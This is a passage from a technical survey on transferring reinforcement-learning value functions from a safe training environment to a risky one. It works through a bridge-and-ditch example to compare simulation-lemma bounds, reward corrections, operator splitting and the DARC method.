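The best-known result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares the values of one fixed policy in two environments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments, and d is the largest total variation distance at any state, the two values differ by at most γd/(1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this can be far too pessimistic. The usual proof moves another d of the probability at every step, so with d = 0.2 it has moved twice the available probability after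 ten steps. They instead tracked the probability that the two environments still share, which is at least (1 − d)^t after t steps, and obtained

|V_p − V_q| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

The bounds can be compared for an agent that always takes the bridge, after rescaling the lemma to rewards that span 20.

| Bound on the fall in value | Size |
|---|---|
| Original simulation lemma | 360 |
| Lobel and Parr | 129 |
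| Largest corrective loss, divided by 1 − γ | 36 |
| Actual fall | 3.6 |

With these rewards and this discount factor, no two values can differ by more than 200, so the original lemma gives the designer no information. The bound from κ is tighter than the other two because it uses the old values from the solved task, which lie within 20 of each other. The simulation lemma has to cover any values the rewards could produce.

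The order can also reverse. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound cannot be improved, using an example that reaches it. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in the first state and 0 in the second. In the first environment the agent always stays where it is, while in the second environment it slips from the first state to the second with probability d at each step and never returns. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the value of the first state falls from 10 to 3.57, a loss of 6.43. The corrective reward in that state is −0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = −1.8, which gives a bound of 18. This is more than the 10 the agent had to lose, because the bound does not account for the agent being able to slip only once.

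Lobel and Parr also bound the loss from acting on the wrong model. A policy that is optimal in the safe environment falls short of the best policy in the risky one by at most the change in the first policy's value between environments plus the change in the second's. Without a prior policy, an agent trained on the safe bridge always crosses it. On the risky bridge it earns 5.4 instead of the 8.1 it could get from the detour, a loss of 2.7. The bridge policy's value changes by 3.6 and the detour policy's by 0, so the bound is 3.6.

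*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the tightness result as a sign that further progress must come from training simulators differently rather than from better analysis of the gap. Its proof of the simulation lemma starts from the fact that the difference in a policy's value is exactly the expected discounted sum of one-step errors along the path the policy takes under the true dynamics. For an agent that always takes the bridge, this sum has one nonzero term, −3.6. The general bounds are loose because they replace the errors on that path with the worst error anywhere. A simulator can therefore be wrong in many places without much harm if the policy rarely goes there in the real environment.

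### Keeping estimates within bounds

Even a loose bound can catch an estimate that is impossible. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, used the limits on K* to confine an agent's values while it learns. For any guess Q, with soft state value V and Bellman residual Δ, the true value satisfies

r + γ( E[V(s′)] + min Δ/(1 − γ) ) ≤ Q*(s, a) ≤ r + γ( E[V(s′)] + max Δ/(1 − γ) ).

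These limits are slightly tighter than those above because they use the exact residual for the first step. Using the old table as the guess gives limits of −27 and 5.4 for the risky bridge's value. The upper limit is exact here because the new dynamics make no action better than before.

The guess can come from an old task or from the agent's own latest table. At each update, the agent moves any value outside the limits to the nearest limit, which is called clipping. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the clipped updates still converge to the right solution. They tested clipping in mazes where the agent went in its chosen direction half the time and sideways otherwise, with the agent's previous table as the guess. Clipping sped up convergence in every maze, mostly by correcting values that were too high.

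They also added clipping to a deep Q-network for MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. Averaged over 20 random initializations, learning was faster and more stable with clipping. These runs used a version of the bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning, and those bounds are not guaranteed to tighten as the agent learns. On the safe bridge, for example, the lower bound would stay at 0.9 even after the agent had found the true value of 9.

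The exact limits require the smallest and largest residuals over all states and actions. The MountainCar experiment instead used the smallest and largest in a batch of 128 recorded transitions, which does not guarantee true bounds. On the risky bridge, for example, if the guess is the old safe table and the batch contains no failed crossing, every residual in the batch is zero. Both limits for the bridge are then 9, so clipping would hold the estimate at 9 although the true value is 5.4.

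Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, worked out how much data would make such estimates reliable in continuous spaces. For accuracy ε in d dimensions, the batch size must grow as (1/ε)^d. The number of actions sampled to estimate each state's value must grow roughly as exp(2β/(1 − γ)), which is e^500 at the β = 5 and γ = 0.98 used in their maze experiments. The theory also assumes that values change smoothly from state to state. The maze results, averaged over 30 random starting tables, were again good, and limits that varied by state and action worked better than constant limits based on the smallest and largest rewards. So far, the case for clipping is much stronger for tables than for large problems.

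### Bounds for a series of tasks

Lecarpentier and colleagues dealt with changes in both reward and dynamics, and did not assume that the agent knew either in advance. Their distance between two tasks begins with a local difference,

D(s, a) = |r̃(s, a) − r(s, a)| + γ Σ V*(s′) |q(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, a)|,

where the sum runs over next states. The full distance then adds the differences that the agent could meet later:

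d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γE_q[ max d(s′, a′) ].

This closely resembles the equation for K*, with absolute values instead of signed changes. The optimal action values of the two tasks differ by at most d(s, a). The distance d does not multiply every local difference by 1/(1 − γ), because it counts later differences only where the agent can reach them. The agent can reach no later differences from the bridge, so d equals D there.

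A drawback of taking absolute values is that the distance then depends on where the scale of values starts. Lecarpentier and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaling the bridge example to that range gives a distance equivalent to 36 in the original units. Shifting all values so that the ditch is at zero would give 3.6, and the bound would still hold, because a constant added to V* cancels out of κ.

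LRMax is a version of RMax that uses this distance. RMax explores by assuming that any action it has not tried often enough has the highest possible value. LRMax instead assumes the old value plus the distance when that is lower. For transitions it has not yet learned, it uses the largest distance that any possible environment would allow, and it lowers that distance as the agent collects data. The lower upper bound on value lets the agent dismiss poor actions sooner. With high probability, this bound never falls below the true value, so the agent needs no more samples than RMax. This is the paper's guarantee against negative transfer, meaning transfer that makes learning worse than starting from scratch.

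The experiments used an 11-by-11 grid with three goal cells. Tasks differed in the goals' rewards (0.8 to 1) and the chance of slipping (0 to 10%). In each of 10 runs, the agent faced 15 tasks drawn from a set of five, with 2,000 episodes of 10 steps each. LRMax learned faster than RMax from the second task onward and never did worse. A rival method, which uses the highest value seen in earlier tasks as its ceiling, did not benefit until the twelfth task, though by then its ceiling was low enough that it hardly had to explore. Combining the two ceilings worked best.

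LRMax was faster when the agent was told in advance how far apart tasks could be, and sometimes transfer helped only when the agent had this information. The agent must also know the transitions it has tried to within an error ε that satisfies γ(1 + ε) < 1. At γ = 0.99, the error must be below about 0.01.

Lecarpentier and colleagues describe the transfer as safe because it cannot degrade learning, but this has little bearing on physical safety. In their experiments, the agent tried an action 10 times before treating its outcomes as known. On the risky bridge, 10 crossings would put it in the ditch twice on average. An optimistic ceiling encourages these trials, and a tighter ceiling prevents them only if it falls below the value of the detour.

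### A floor from the old policy

A lower bound is easier to find than an upper one, because the best policy for the new task must do at least as well as the old policy. *ModelDiff* (Liu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact for tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards. The old policy's value on the new task is its old value plus the discounted sum of the reward differences it encounters. *ModelDiff* calculates this sum symbolically from the reward difference, which is often simpler than either reward. In a reservoir problem, for instance, the difference was an extra penalty for low water.

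A deep Q-network then trains with the resulting floor, which replaces any training target that falls below it. The floor is high and speeds up learning when the old policy is good, but the network soon exceeds the low floor that a bad policy gives. Liu and colleagues proved that value iteration with a valid floor converges at least as fast as without one.

The researchers compared the floor method with learning from scratch, starting from the old values, and sometimes following the old policy during exploration. They ran each test 10 times on three problems, which were reservoir management, electricity generation and moving an object to a goal. When the old policy suited the new task, all the transfer methods beat learning from scratch, and the floor method was fastest. When the old policy did not suit the task, the floor method performed about as well as learning from scratch, while the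 other two transfer methods were slower. In the object-moving problem, where the researchers had swapped the rewards of the two goals, the network that started from the old values got stuck. The floor method still helped when the old policy had received only 30% of its full training.

The method needs analytic models of both tasks, including their shared dynamics. In principle it extends to a change of dynamics, because the old policy's value under the new dynamics q is its old value plus the discounted sum of its one-step errors, but calculating that sum requires q. The calculation may also be less simple, since the errors depend on the old value function, which can be complicated even when the physical change is small. A floor calculated with the safe dynamics would be worse than no floor, because it would hold the risky bridge's value at 9 or more, above the detour's 8.1, and the agent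 would keep choosing the bridge however often it fell.

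## Is a task solved in a safe environment also solved in a risky one?

An agent that takes its table of values from the safe bridge to the risky one has the wrong values for its task, and it needs data from the risky bridge to correct them. Adamczyk and colleagues noticed that the uncorrected table still exactly solves another task on the risky bridge, with the same dynamics q but a different reward. Their proposal about safe environments rests on this result, Theorem 9 of the 2022 paper.

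### The task that the old table solves

Suppose we put the old Q* and V* into the soft Bellman equation for the risky dynamics and ask which reward would make the equation hold. There is only one:

r̄(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE_q[V*(s′)].

This is the induced reward. A soft Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* is the optimal value function for r̄ under q, and the old policy π* is optimal too. Replacing Q* with r + γE_p[V*(s′)] gives the form in the paper:

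r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ( E_p[V*(s′)] − E_q[V*(s′)] ).

The induced reward is therefore the original reward minus κ, the corrective reward for the change of dynamics. On the bridge, it differs from the true reward in one place.

| State and action | True reward | Induced reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, bridge | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 6 = 3.6 |
| A, detour | 0 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |
| B, go on | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
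| G, leave | +10 | +10 |
| D, leave | −10 | −10 |

In the induced task, the agent receives a bonus of 3.6 every time it steps onto the bridge, whether or not the bridge holds. This raises the bridge's value from 5.4 to 9, so taking the bridge on 71% of trips is optimal, even though the agent then ends up in the ditch on 14% of trips.

The bonus equals the expected value the agent loses when q replaces p. Designers usually make an environment safe by removing bad outcomes, so the loss is largest for the actions most dangerous in the real environment. The old table then solves a task that rewards the agent for taking those risks.

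The old policy can still be right if the change in dynamics lowers the expected return by the same amount everywhere, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. It can be nearly right if the reductions are similar. If the step from A to B also dropped the agent into the ditch one time in five, the detour would be worth 4.68 and the bridge 5.4. The best policy would take the bridge 67% of the time, close to the old 71%, although both values in the table would be far too high.

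### The argument for experimenting in safety

The proposal to learn in a safe environment and use the results in a risky one has three premises:

- Experiments in the safe environment do no harm.
- Every solution found there also solves some task in the risky environment.
- The agent can turn those solutions into a solution to the task that someone wants done there.

Training in the safe environment is assumed to cause no harm, but an environment can be harmless in two ways. It can make the bad outcome impossible, as a fence around a ditch does, or it can simulate the outcome, so that the agent falls into the ditch without hurting anyone. The safe bridge is harmless in the first way, so an agent that trains there learns less about danger than one that trains in a good simulator.

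Theorem 9 establishes that every solution carries over, but this doesn't depend on the agent having learned the table in the safe environment. The substitution into the Bellman equation shows that any bounded table is optimal under q for the reward it induces. For example, a table of zeros is optimal for a reward of zero, and a table of random numbers is optimal for some other reward. Safe training can produce a table whose induced reward is close to the reward someone wants, and how close depends on how similar p and q are.

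The agent also needs to know something about q to tell which task it has solved. It doesn't need a model of p, because γE_p[V*(s′)] equals Q* − r, the relation that Adamczyk used to infer where actions lead. But the bonus on the bridge is 18 times the failure rate, which an agent that has only crossed the safe bridge doesn't know. The bonus is 3.6 if the bridge fails 20% of the time and 0.18 if it fails 1% of the time.

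The remaining premise, that the agent can get from these solutions to the one it needs, takes the most work to establish. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest either choosing the safe task so that its solution is the one needed in the risky environment, or correcting or combining the solutions the agent already has.

### Choosing the right safe task

Adamczyk and colleagues call the choice of safe task an inverse problem. The agent learns in the safe environment p, so the problem is to find a reward r̂ for p whose solution also solves the desired task in the risky environment q. Their description swaps the two environments, referring to a task solved in q that also solves the desired task in p.

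The solution has to be Q̃*, the optimal value function of the risky task. The reward that makes Q̃* optimal under p follows from Theorem 9 with the environments exchanged:

r̂(s, a) = Q̃*(s, a) − γE_p[Ṽ*(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ( E_q[Ṽ*(s′)] − E_p[Ṽ*(s′)] ).

For the bridge, this is 0.9 × (6 − 10) = −3.6. If the designer subtracts 3.6 from the reward for crossing the safe bridge, the agent learns that crossing is worth 5.4 and crosses on 6% of trips. This value and frequency are correct for the risky bridge, and the agent learns them without going near the ditch.

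The formula is hard to use in general because it contains Ṽ*, which is part of the solution the designer is looking for. The toll is easy to calculate here only because the values of the goal and the ditch don't depend on the bridge. If the agent had to cross more unreliable bridges later on, the designer would first need to know the true values of those bridges.

The same formula appeared earlier in control engineering. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, studied controllers that plan ahead with a model, carry out the first action, and then plan again. They proved that such a controller can follow the best policy for the real system even if its model is wrong, provided that it minimizes a suitable total cost. The cost of each step is the real system's optimal action value minus the discounted average of the real system's optimal state value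 over the next states the model predicts. The total must also include the true optimal value of the state where the plan ends.

Gros and Zanon point out that this cost may be hard to evaluate, so their method learns it from data from the real system. The method also has to learn any constraint that involves the state, because a wrong model predicts the wrong states. Constraints that involve only the actions can stay as they are.

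A designer who cares only about the policy has more freedom in choosing the toll. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that gives the correct values and one that gives only the correct best action in every state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, any toll above 0.9 on the safe bridge makes the detour the better route, so the designer doesn't need to know that the failure rate is 20%, only that it is above 5%. With a prior policy, however, the probability of taking each route depends on the difference in value between them, so the toll has to be exactly 3.6.

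A designer can also search for the right simulator instead of calculating it. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) does this with two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy in the simulator. The outer loop runs that policy on the real system, computes how a small change to the simulator would change the trained policy, and adjusts the simulator's dynamics and reward in the direction that improves real performance.

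The two-loop method was tested on two small decision problems and a simulated quadcopter. The "real" quadcopter was a second copy of the simulator, and the training copy started with half the correct mass. A policy trained only in the training copy hovered in the wrong place. The two-loop method eliminated this error. The mass it settled on was still wrong, but it didn't need to be right because the outer loop optimizes performance rather than the accuracy of the model. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the "real" system also reduced the error.

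This approach doesn't avoid the danger, because the outer loop learns from how policies trained in the simulator perform in the real environment. The first of these policies is trained before the simulator has been corrected, so it would cross the bridge.

### Correcting the reward in rounds

The designer can also approach r̂ by repetition. The agent solves the safe task with the true reward, and the designer uses the resulting values in place of the unknown Ṽ*. This gives a new reward for the safe environment, which the agent solves in turn:

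r̂ₖ₊₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ( E_q[Vₖ(s′)] − E_p[Vₖ(s′)] ).

Here Vₖ is the optimal soft value function under p for the reward r̂ₖ, and r̂₀ is the true reward. If the values stop changing, they are correct for the risky task. The optimal action values then satisfy Q = r̂ + γE_p[V], and substituting the formula for r̂ cancels the averages over p, which leaves Q = r + γE_q[V], the Bellman equation of the risky task.

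Whether the values stop changing depends on how different the environments are. Let d be the largest L1 distance between p and q at any state and action. The L1 distance is the sum of |q(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, a)| over next states, which is twice the total variation distance. If the largest error in Vₖ is e, the next reward is wrong by at most γde. An error of that size in every reward can change the optimal values by at most γde/(1 − γ), because the errors add up over the discounted future. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most

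γd / (1 − γ).

The rounds are certain to converge if this factor is below 1, which means γd < 1 − γ.

The risky bridge doesn't meet this condition. Its L1 distance is 0.4, because the probability of reaching the goal falls by 0.2 and the probability of ending in the ditch rises by 0.2. With γ = 0.9, γd is therefore 0.36, well above 0.1, and the factor is 3.6. Convergence is guaranteed only for failure rates below 5.6% when γ = 0.9, and below 0.5% when γ = 0.99.

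Even so, one correction is enough. The first solution already gives the correct values for the goal (10) and the ditch (−10). The designer uses them to calculate the toll of 3.6, the agent solves the safe task again, and the next correction changes nothing. More generally, if no path contains more than n actions with changed outcomes, the values are exact after n corrections. This condition rules out cases where the agent can repeat a changed action indefinitely.

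In Lobel and Parr's two-state example, the agent earns 1 at each step in the first state but risks slipping out of it. The true value of that state is 3.57, but the estimates from successive rounds are 10, −8, 24.4 and −33.9, and their errors keep growing.

The first solution, 10, is too high, so the penalty for slipping is also too high, at 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 per step. In the safe environment the agent never leaves the first state, so it incurs this penalty at every step, and its value falls to −8. The next correction overshoots in the other direction. Changing the reward by only half the calculated amount each time fixes the problem in this example. The values become 10, 1, 4.6, 3.2 and 3.7, and settle at 3.57.

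### Operator splitting

Rakhsha, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Splitting Value Iteration*, developed the same procedure for ordinary reinforcement learning, for a different reason. They wanted to solve a task in a slow or expensive environment by doing most of the computation in an approximate model that is easier to run. In the terms used here, the approximate model is p and the true environment is q. The name comes from a method for solving large systems of linear equations, which splits a matrix into a part that is easy to invert and a remainder. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is such a system. The easy part uses p, and the remainder is the difference between p and q.

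They proved that each round multiplies the error by at most γd/(1 − γ), and warned that the method can diverge if the model is too inaccurate. Each sweep of ordinary value iteration in the true environment multiplies the error by at most γ, so a round has the better guarantee when d is below 1 − γ. For a bridge that fails 1% of the time, the factor per round is 0.18 at γ = 0.9, so three rounds reduce the error bound about as much as 49 sweeps.

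These guarantees can be very pessimistic. Rakhsha and colleagues illustrate the method with a fixed policy in a two-state problem, where the true values are −5.18 and 0.18. A fairly accurate model gives −2.77 and 2.59. Its guaranteed factor is 0.9, but a single correction gives the true values. A much worse model has a guaranteed factor of 5.4, which would allow the error to grow quickly, but every round after the first shrinks the error to 62% of its previous size.

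They also tested the method in a 6-by-6 grid with a cliff, using models with different amounts of error. It took fewer rounds than value iteration took sweeps, while policies based on the model alone remained suboptimal. A second version, OS-Dyna, learns both the model and the corrected reward from samples. It found the best policy much faster than Q-learning, which uses no model. Dyna, a standard method that treats its learned model as accurate, never found the best policy because they had built an error into the model.

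The experiments are good evidence that reward corrections can make up for a poor model, but they are less relevant to safe training. The researchers added error by blurring the true probabilities over next states that were already possible, so the model still included every danger in the true grid, unlike a fenced environment. OS-Dyna also drew its samples from randomly chosen states and actions in the true grid, and the researchers scored the policies it learned without counting falls during learning.

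Every round also needs the average E_q[Vₖ(s′)], which limits how much the inverse problem can improve safety. If the designer can calculate this average from a trusted description of the risky environment, they can also run value iteration directly on that description, without anyone crossing a real bridge. The rounds then save computing time but don't prevent any accidents. Without such a description, the designer has to estimate the average from real crossings.

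### Correcting the dynamics instead

The designer can also leave the reward alone and correct the model's probabilities. In *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Kemertas and colleagues (2023) find the smallest change to the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that makes certain averages match the true environment. If one of these is the average of the true optimal value function, planning with the corrected model gives the correct values. That function isn't available in advance, so their method, MoCoVI, uses the value functions from its earlier rounds.

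Using several earlier value functions helps because a weighted sum of them may be close to the true one, even if none is accurate alone. MoCoVI's guaranteed convergence rate improves as this approximation gets better, and it is better than the corresponding rate for operator splitting when the best weighted sum has less than a third of the error of the latest value function. MoCoVI also has an error bound that stays finite in some cases where operator splitting can diverge.

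Over 20 runs in the same 6-by-6 grid, MoCoVI converged in a few rounds on average, even when the model gave equal probability to every possible next state. Operator splitting and value iteration were much slower. A version that learned from samples also did best, provided it used two or three earlier value functions.

However, this method can't correct the safe bridge. It multiplies the model's probability of each next state by an exponential factor, and the safe environment gives the ditch a probability of zero, so the corrected probability is also zero. The average value after a crossing should be 6, but the corrected model can only give 10. If the safe bridge failed once in 100 simulated crossings, the method could raise that rate to one in five and give the correct average.

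It therefore needs the support condition, which requires every transition possible in the risky environment to also be possible in the safe one. A correction to the reward doesn't need this condition, because a penalty can represent an outcome that never happens in the safe environment. The designer still has to know how bad that outcome is to set the penalty.

### Correcting or combining the old solutions

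We can also start from the solutions the agent already has, rather than choose the right safe task. By Theorem 9, each solves a task in the risky environment. These tasks all have the dynamics q and differ only in their rewards, so the theorems about changing and combining rewards apply to them.

Theorem 9 doesn't help an agent that has only one old solution. The agent has solved the task with reward r̄ and wants to solve the one with reward r. The two rewards differ by κ, which is −3.6 for the bridge, and the agent has to learn the correction for this difference under q. Without Theorem 9, it would have learned the same correction, K*, for the change of dynamics.

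Several old solutions together can solve more tasks than one can alone. Suppose the agent has solved the safe bridge both without a toll and with a toll of 4. On the risky bridge, the induced rewards for crossing are 3.6 and −0.4. If the first solution has a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 0.9, the average reward is zero, as the real task requires. The same weights give the bridge its correct value, 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4.

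The agent learned both tables in the safe environment, but the weights depend on the failure rate. If the bridge failed 10% of the time, the weights would have to be 0.55 and 0.45. Estimating one failure rate may still take much less experience than learning a whole table, so combining old solutions could be worthwhile when the environments differ in only a few ways. With many unreliable bridges, each with its own failure rate, there might be no combination that is correct for all of them. An average of value functions also needs a correction at earlier states if the old policies disagree, and the agent has to learn that correction under q as well.

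*Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar method in robotics, which uses the simulator's value function V as a potential for reward shaping. The robot receives the extra reward γV(s′) − V(s) and looks only a few steps ahead. The robot is meant to use the simulator's values to tell which states to aim for, and to learn how to reach them from a small amount of real experience.

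With a horizon of one step, an agent on the risky bridge would receive 9 − 8.65 = 0.35 when the bridge holds and −9 − 8.65 = −17.65 when it fails. The average is −3.25, compared with −0.55 for the detour, so the agent would learn to take the bridge on 6% of trips, the correct rate. It would still have to learn that average from real crossings. With a short horizon, the agent also relies on the simulator's values for everything after it. The shaping theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged when the agent counts all future rewards, but not when it counts only those from the next few steps.

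*Simulation Distillation* (2026) describes a method that keeps the reward and value models from simulation fixed and adapts the dynamics model to real data. On two manipulation tasks and two walking tasks for four-legged robots, it improved more efficiently and reliably than earlier fine-tuning methods, which often collapsed or made little progress. But the frozen values could limit the robot's performance when they no longer distinguished good real behavior from very good behavior. The researchers suggest that near-perfect success may require updating the values as well.

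### Dangers the agent has never met

So far, the old table has contained the correct value of −10 for the ditch. An agent that began with a table of zeros and learned only by starting at A in the safe environment would still have a zero for the ditch.

Suppose this agent is told, correctly, that the real bridge fails 8% of the time. It calculates the value of crossing as 0.9 × (0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 0) = 8.28. This is more than the detour's 8.1, so an agent that maximizes reward alone crosses. The true value of crossing is 0.9 × (0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 10) = 7.56, so the detour is better.

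| Failure rate | True value of the bridge | Value if the ditch counts as 0 | Better route | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.64 | 8.82 | Bridge | Bridge |
| 8% | 7.56 | 8.28 | Detour | Bridge |
| 20% | 5.4 | 7.2 | Detour | Detour |

The agent makes the wrong choice whenever the failure rate is between 5% and 10%. With β = 1 and a failure rate of 8%, it would take the bridge on 55% of trips instead of 37%.

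A better estimate of the failure rate wouldn't help, because the agent already knows it exactly. Theorem 9 can't be used to detect the problem either, because it applies to any table. The table with a zero for the ditch is optimal for an induced reward that gives 0.72 for stepping onto the bridge and 0 for the ditch. Correcting the reward in rounds would converge to a toll of 0.72 instead of the correct 1.44.

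In a simulator, the designer can solve this problem by starting some training episodes in the ditch. The agent then learns the ditch's value of −10 without any real harm. The designer has to know that the ditch exists and give it a realistic reward. This method doesn't work in a fenced environment, which is safe because the fence keeps the agent out of the ditch.

The designer could instead give every unvisited state a low value. A default of −10 would happen to be right for the ditch. A default of −100 would make the agent avoid the bridge whenever the failure rate was above 0.9%, so it would take the longer route unnecessarily at rates between 0.9% and 5%.

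## How much data from the risky environment is still needed?

Even if the risky bridge's failure rate is the only unknown, the agent must still cross the bridge to estimate it. Each crossing is worth 9 if the bridge holds and −9 if it fails. If the bridge fails 20% of the time, the standard deviation is 7.2 and the detour is better by 2.7 on average. The agent then needs about 28 crossings, with five or six expected falls, before that difference is twice the standard error. If the bridge failed 6% of the time, the difference would be only 0.18, and the agent would need about 2,250 crossings and 135 falls to meet the same standard. The experiment would hardly be worth running, because the wrong choice loses so little per trip.

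Safe data is easier to collect than risky data. One way to use it is to change the reward during safe training so that the agent practices only what would also work in the risky environment. Another is to learn a baseline from safe data and then learn a correction to it from a small amount of risky data.

### Penalizing unrealistic transitions

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, took the first approach. Their method, DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), trains the agent in the safe environment but penalizes transitions that would be less likely in the risky one.

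The derivation starts from an ideal distribution over whole paths in the risky environment. In the notation used here, the probability of a path is proportional to the product over its steps of

π0(a|s) q(s′|s, a) exp(βr(s, a)).

An agent that follows policy π in the safe environment produces a path with probability equal to the product of π(a|s) p(s′|s, a). DARC looks for the policy whose paths have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal ones. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two products. Dividing it by β and changing the sign gives, up to a constant, the quantity to maximize:

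E_p[ Σ ( r(s, a) − (1/β) log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) + (1/β) log( q(s′|s, a) / p(s′|s, a) ) ) ].

The first two terms are the usual entropy-regularized objective, without discounting. The third is the correction, which is zero where the environments agree and negative for transitions that are more likely in the safe environment than in the risky one. Eysenbach and colleagues use β = 1 and a bonus for randomness, which gives the same policy as a uniform prior.

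The method assumes the support condition because otherwise the best behavior in the risky environment might include transitions that the agent can't practice in the safe one. The safe environment may contain extra transitions, but the correction discourages the agent from using them.

The agent usually knows neither p nor q, but it needs only their ratio, which two classifiers can estimate. Both classifiers guess which environment a sample came from. One sees the state, the action and the next state, and the other sees only the state and action. If "odds" means the probability of the risky environment divided by that of the safe one, then

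log( q(s′|s, a) / p(s′|s, a) ) = log odds(s, a, s′) − log odds(s, a).

Suppose the agent has records of 1,000 safe crossings and 10 risky ones, and the bridge held in 8 of those 10. The odds that a record came from the risky environment are 8 to 1,000 for a crossing that reached the goal and 10 to 1,000 for any crossing. Their ratio is 0.8, the correct probability that the bridge holds in the risky environment. With the first classifier alone, the agent would get log 0.008 = −4.8, mostly because risky records are scarce. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the second classifier, performance fell considerably.

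### Why the agent still crosses the bridge

The log ratio for a successful crossing is log 0.8 = −0.22, whereas the exact correction for the change of dynamics is −3.6. With DARC at β = 1, the bridge therefore appears to be worth 8.78 instead of the correct 5.4. The agent takes it on 66% of trips, compared with 71% without any correction and 6% under the best policy. In the risky environment, DARC recovers only about an eighth of the value that the uncorrected policy loses.

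The support condition fails here, as it does wherever a designer makes an environment safe by removing the danger. The classifiers would label a fall as certain to come from the risky environment, but no fall occurs during safe training, so the agent never receives that information.

Meeting the support condition isn't enough to solve the problem, though. Suppose the practice bridge also fails occasionally.

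| Failure rate in practice | Value of the bridge in practice | Average DARC correction | Correction needed | Trips by bridge after DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −0.22 | −3.6 | 66% |
| 1% | 8.82 | −0.18 | −3.42 | 63% |
| 10% | 7.2 | −0.04 | −1.8 | 28% |
| 20% | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 6% |

At a practice failure rate of 1%, every risky transition is possible in the safe environment, but the agent still usually crosses. It even receives a bonus of log 20 = 3.0 for falling, because falls are 20 times as common on the real bridge. The policy improves in later rows of the table because the practice bridge becomes more realistic.

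The average correction for an action is −1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. It measures how much the outcome probabilities differ, regardless of how bad the outcomes are, so the correction on the safe bridge would still be −0.22 if the penalty for the ditch were 1,000 instead of 10. The correction also shrinks as β grows, but the value lost to failures does not.

This is because the ideal distribution, computed from the discounted totals, gives weight 0.8e⁹ to a crossing that holds, 0.2e⁻⁹ to a crossing that fails, and e^8.1 to the detour. Failed crossings therefore make up only a few billionths of the ideal paths, as if the agent could avoid falling by choosing better. Falls are bad luck, so this agent cannot achieve such a distribution, though Todorov's controllers could. The bridge's share of the ideal paths is 66%, which DARC reproduces exactly.

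At β = 1, DARC would make the detour the more likely choice only if the bridge failed more than 59% of the time, even though the detour is already the better route at a 5% failure rate.

### Where the log ratio works

The method is much better suited to transitions that are impossible in the real environment. As q approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where a wall blocks the direct route in the real environment but not in the practice one. Ordinary training produces a policy that runs into the wall, while DARC produces one that goes around it.

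Four further tasks used simulated robots. In three, the robot (an arm, a two-legged "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant") had one joint disabled in the target environment only. In the fourth, an obstacle stopped the cheetah from running backwards. The agent collected ten transitions in the practice environment for each one in the target. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat an agent trained directly in the target, while using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience.

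Simpler methods sometimes did as well. Training in the practice environment and then fine-tuning in the target was about as good for the arm and the cheetah with disabled joints. Training only in the target, with ten updates per transition, was also about as good for the arm. Methods that learn a model of the dynamics did well on these two tasks but poorly on the ant, whose state has many more dimensions.

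The obstacle task violates the support condition because the cheetah can bounce off the obstacle only in the target environment. DARC still succeeded, since the cheetah could earn its reward by running forward and never needed to learn about the bounce. The bridge would be a similar case if the agent had a strong enough reason to avoid it.

In another experiment, a simulated humanoid received no reward. Practice episodes always lasted 300 steps, while target episodes ended when the robot fell. DARC learned to keep the robot standing for nearly the whole episode, because an episode cannot continue after a fall in the target environment. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that safety may emerge from this kind of adaptation. However, the robot could fall during practice, and falls had an effect in the target environment that the classifiers could detect, neither of which is true of the fenced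 ditch.

DARC also guarantees that its policy falls short of the best policy for the target by at most 4R√(ε/2), provided that the best policy earns about the same in both environments. R is the largest possible return, and ε limits the total divergence between the two dynamics along a policy's path. The best policy for the risky bridge meets the assumption well because it nearly always takes the detour. DARC's own policy accumulates a divergence of 0.15. With ε set to that value and R to 9, the guarantee allows a loss of nearly 10. The actual loss is 1.2, so the guarantee holds but is too loose to be useful as a warning about the bridge.

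The classifiers also need data from the risky environment, which the algorithm collects by running its current policy there. Under a policy that crosses on 66% of trips, the agent would end up in the ditch on 13% of all trips.

### Copying the path instead of the policy

Even when DARC finds good paths in the practice environment, the same policy may not produce them in the target. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* by reversing the disabled-joint experiment. They disabled the joint in the practice environment and left it working in the target. Commands to the disabled joint have no effect during practice, so the agent has no reason to learn sensible ones, but in the target those commands move the robot. Across four robots, DARC's reward was about 40% lower in the target than in the practice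 environment.

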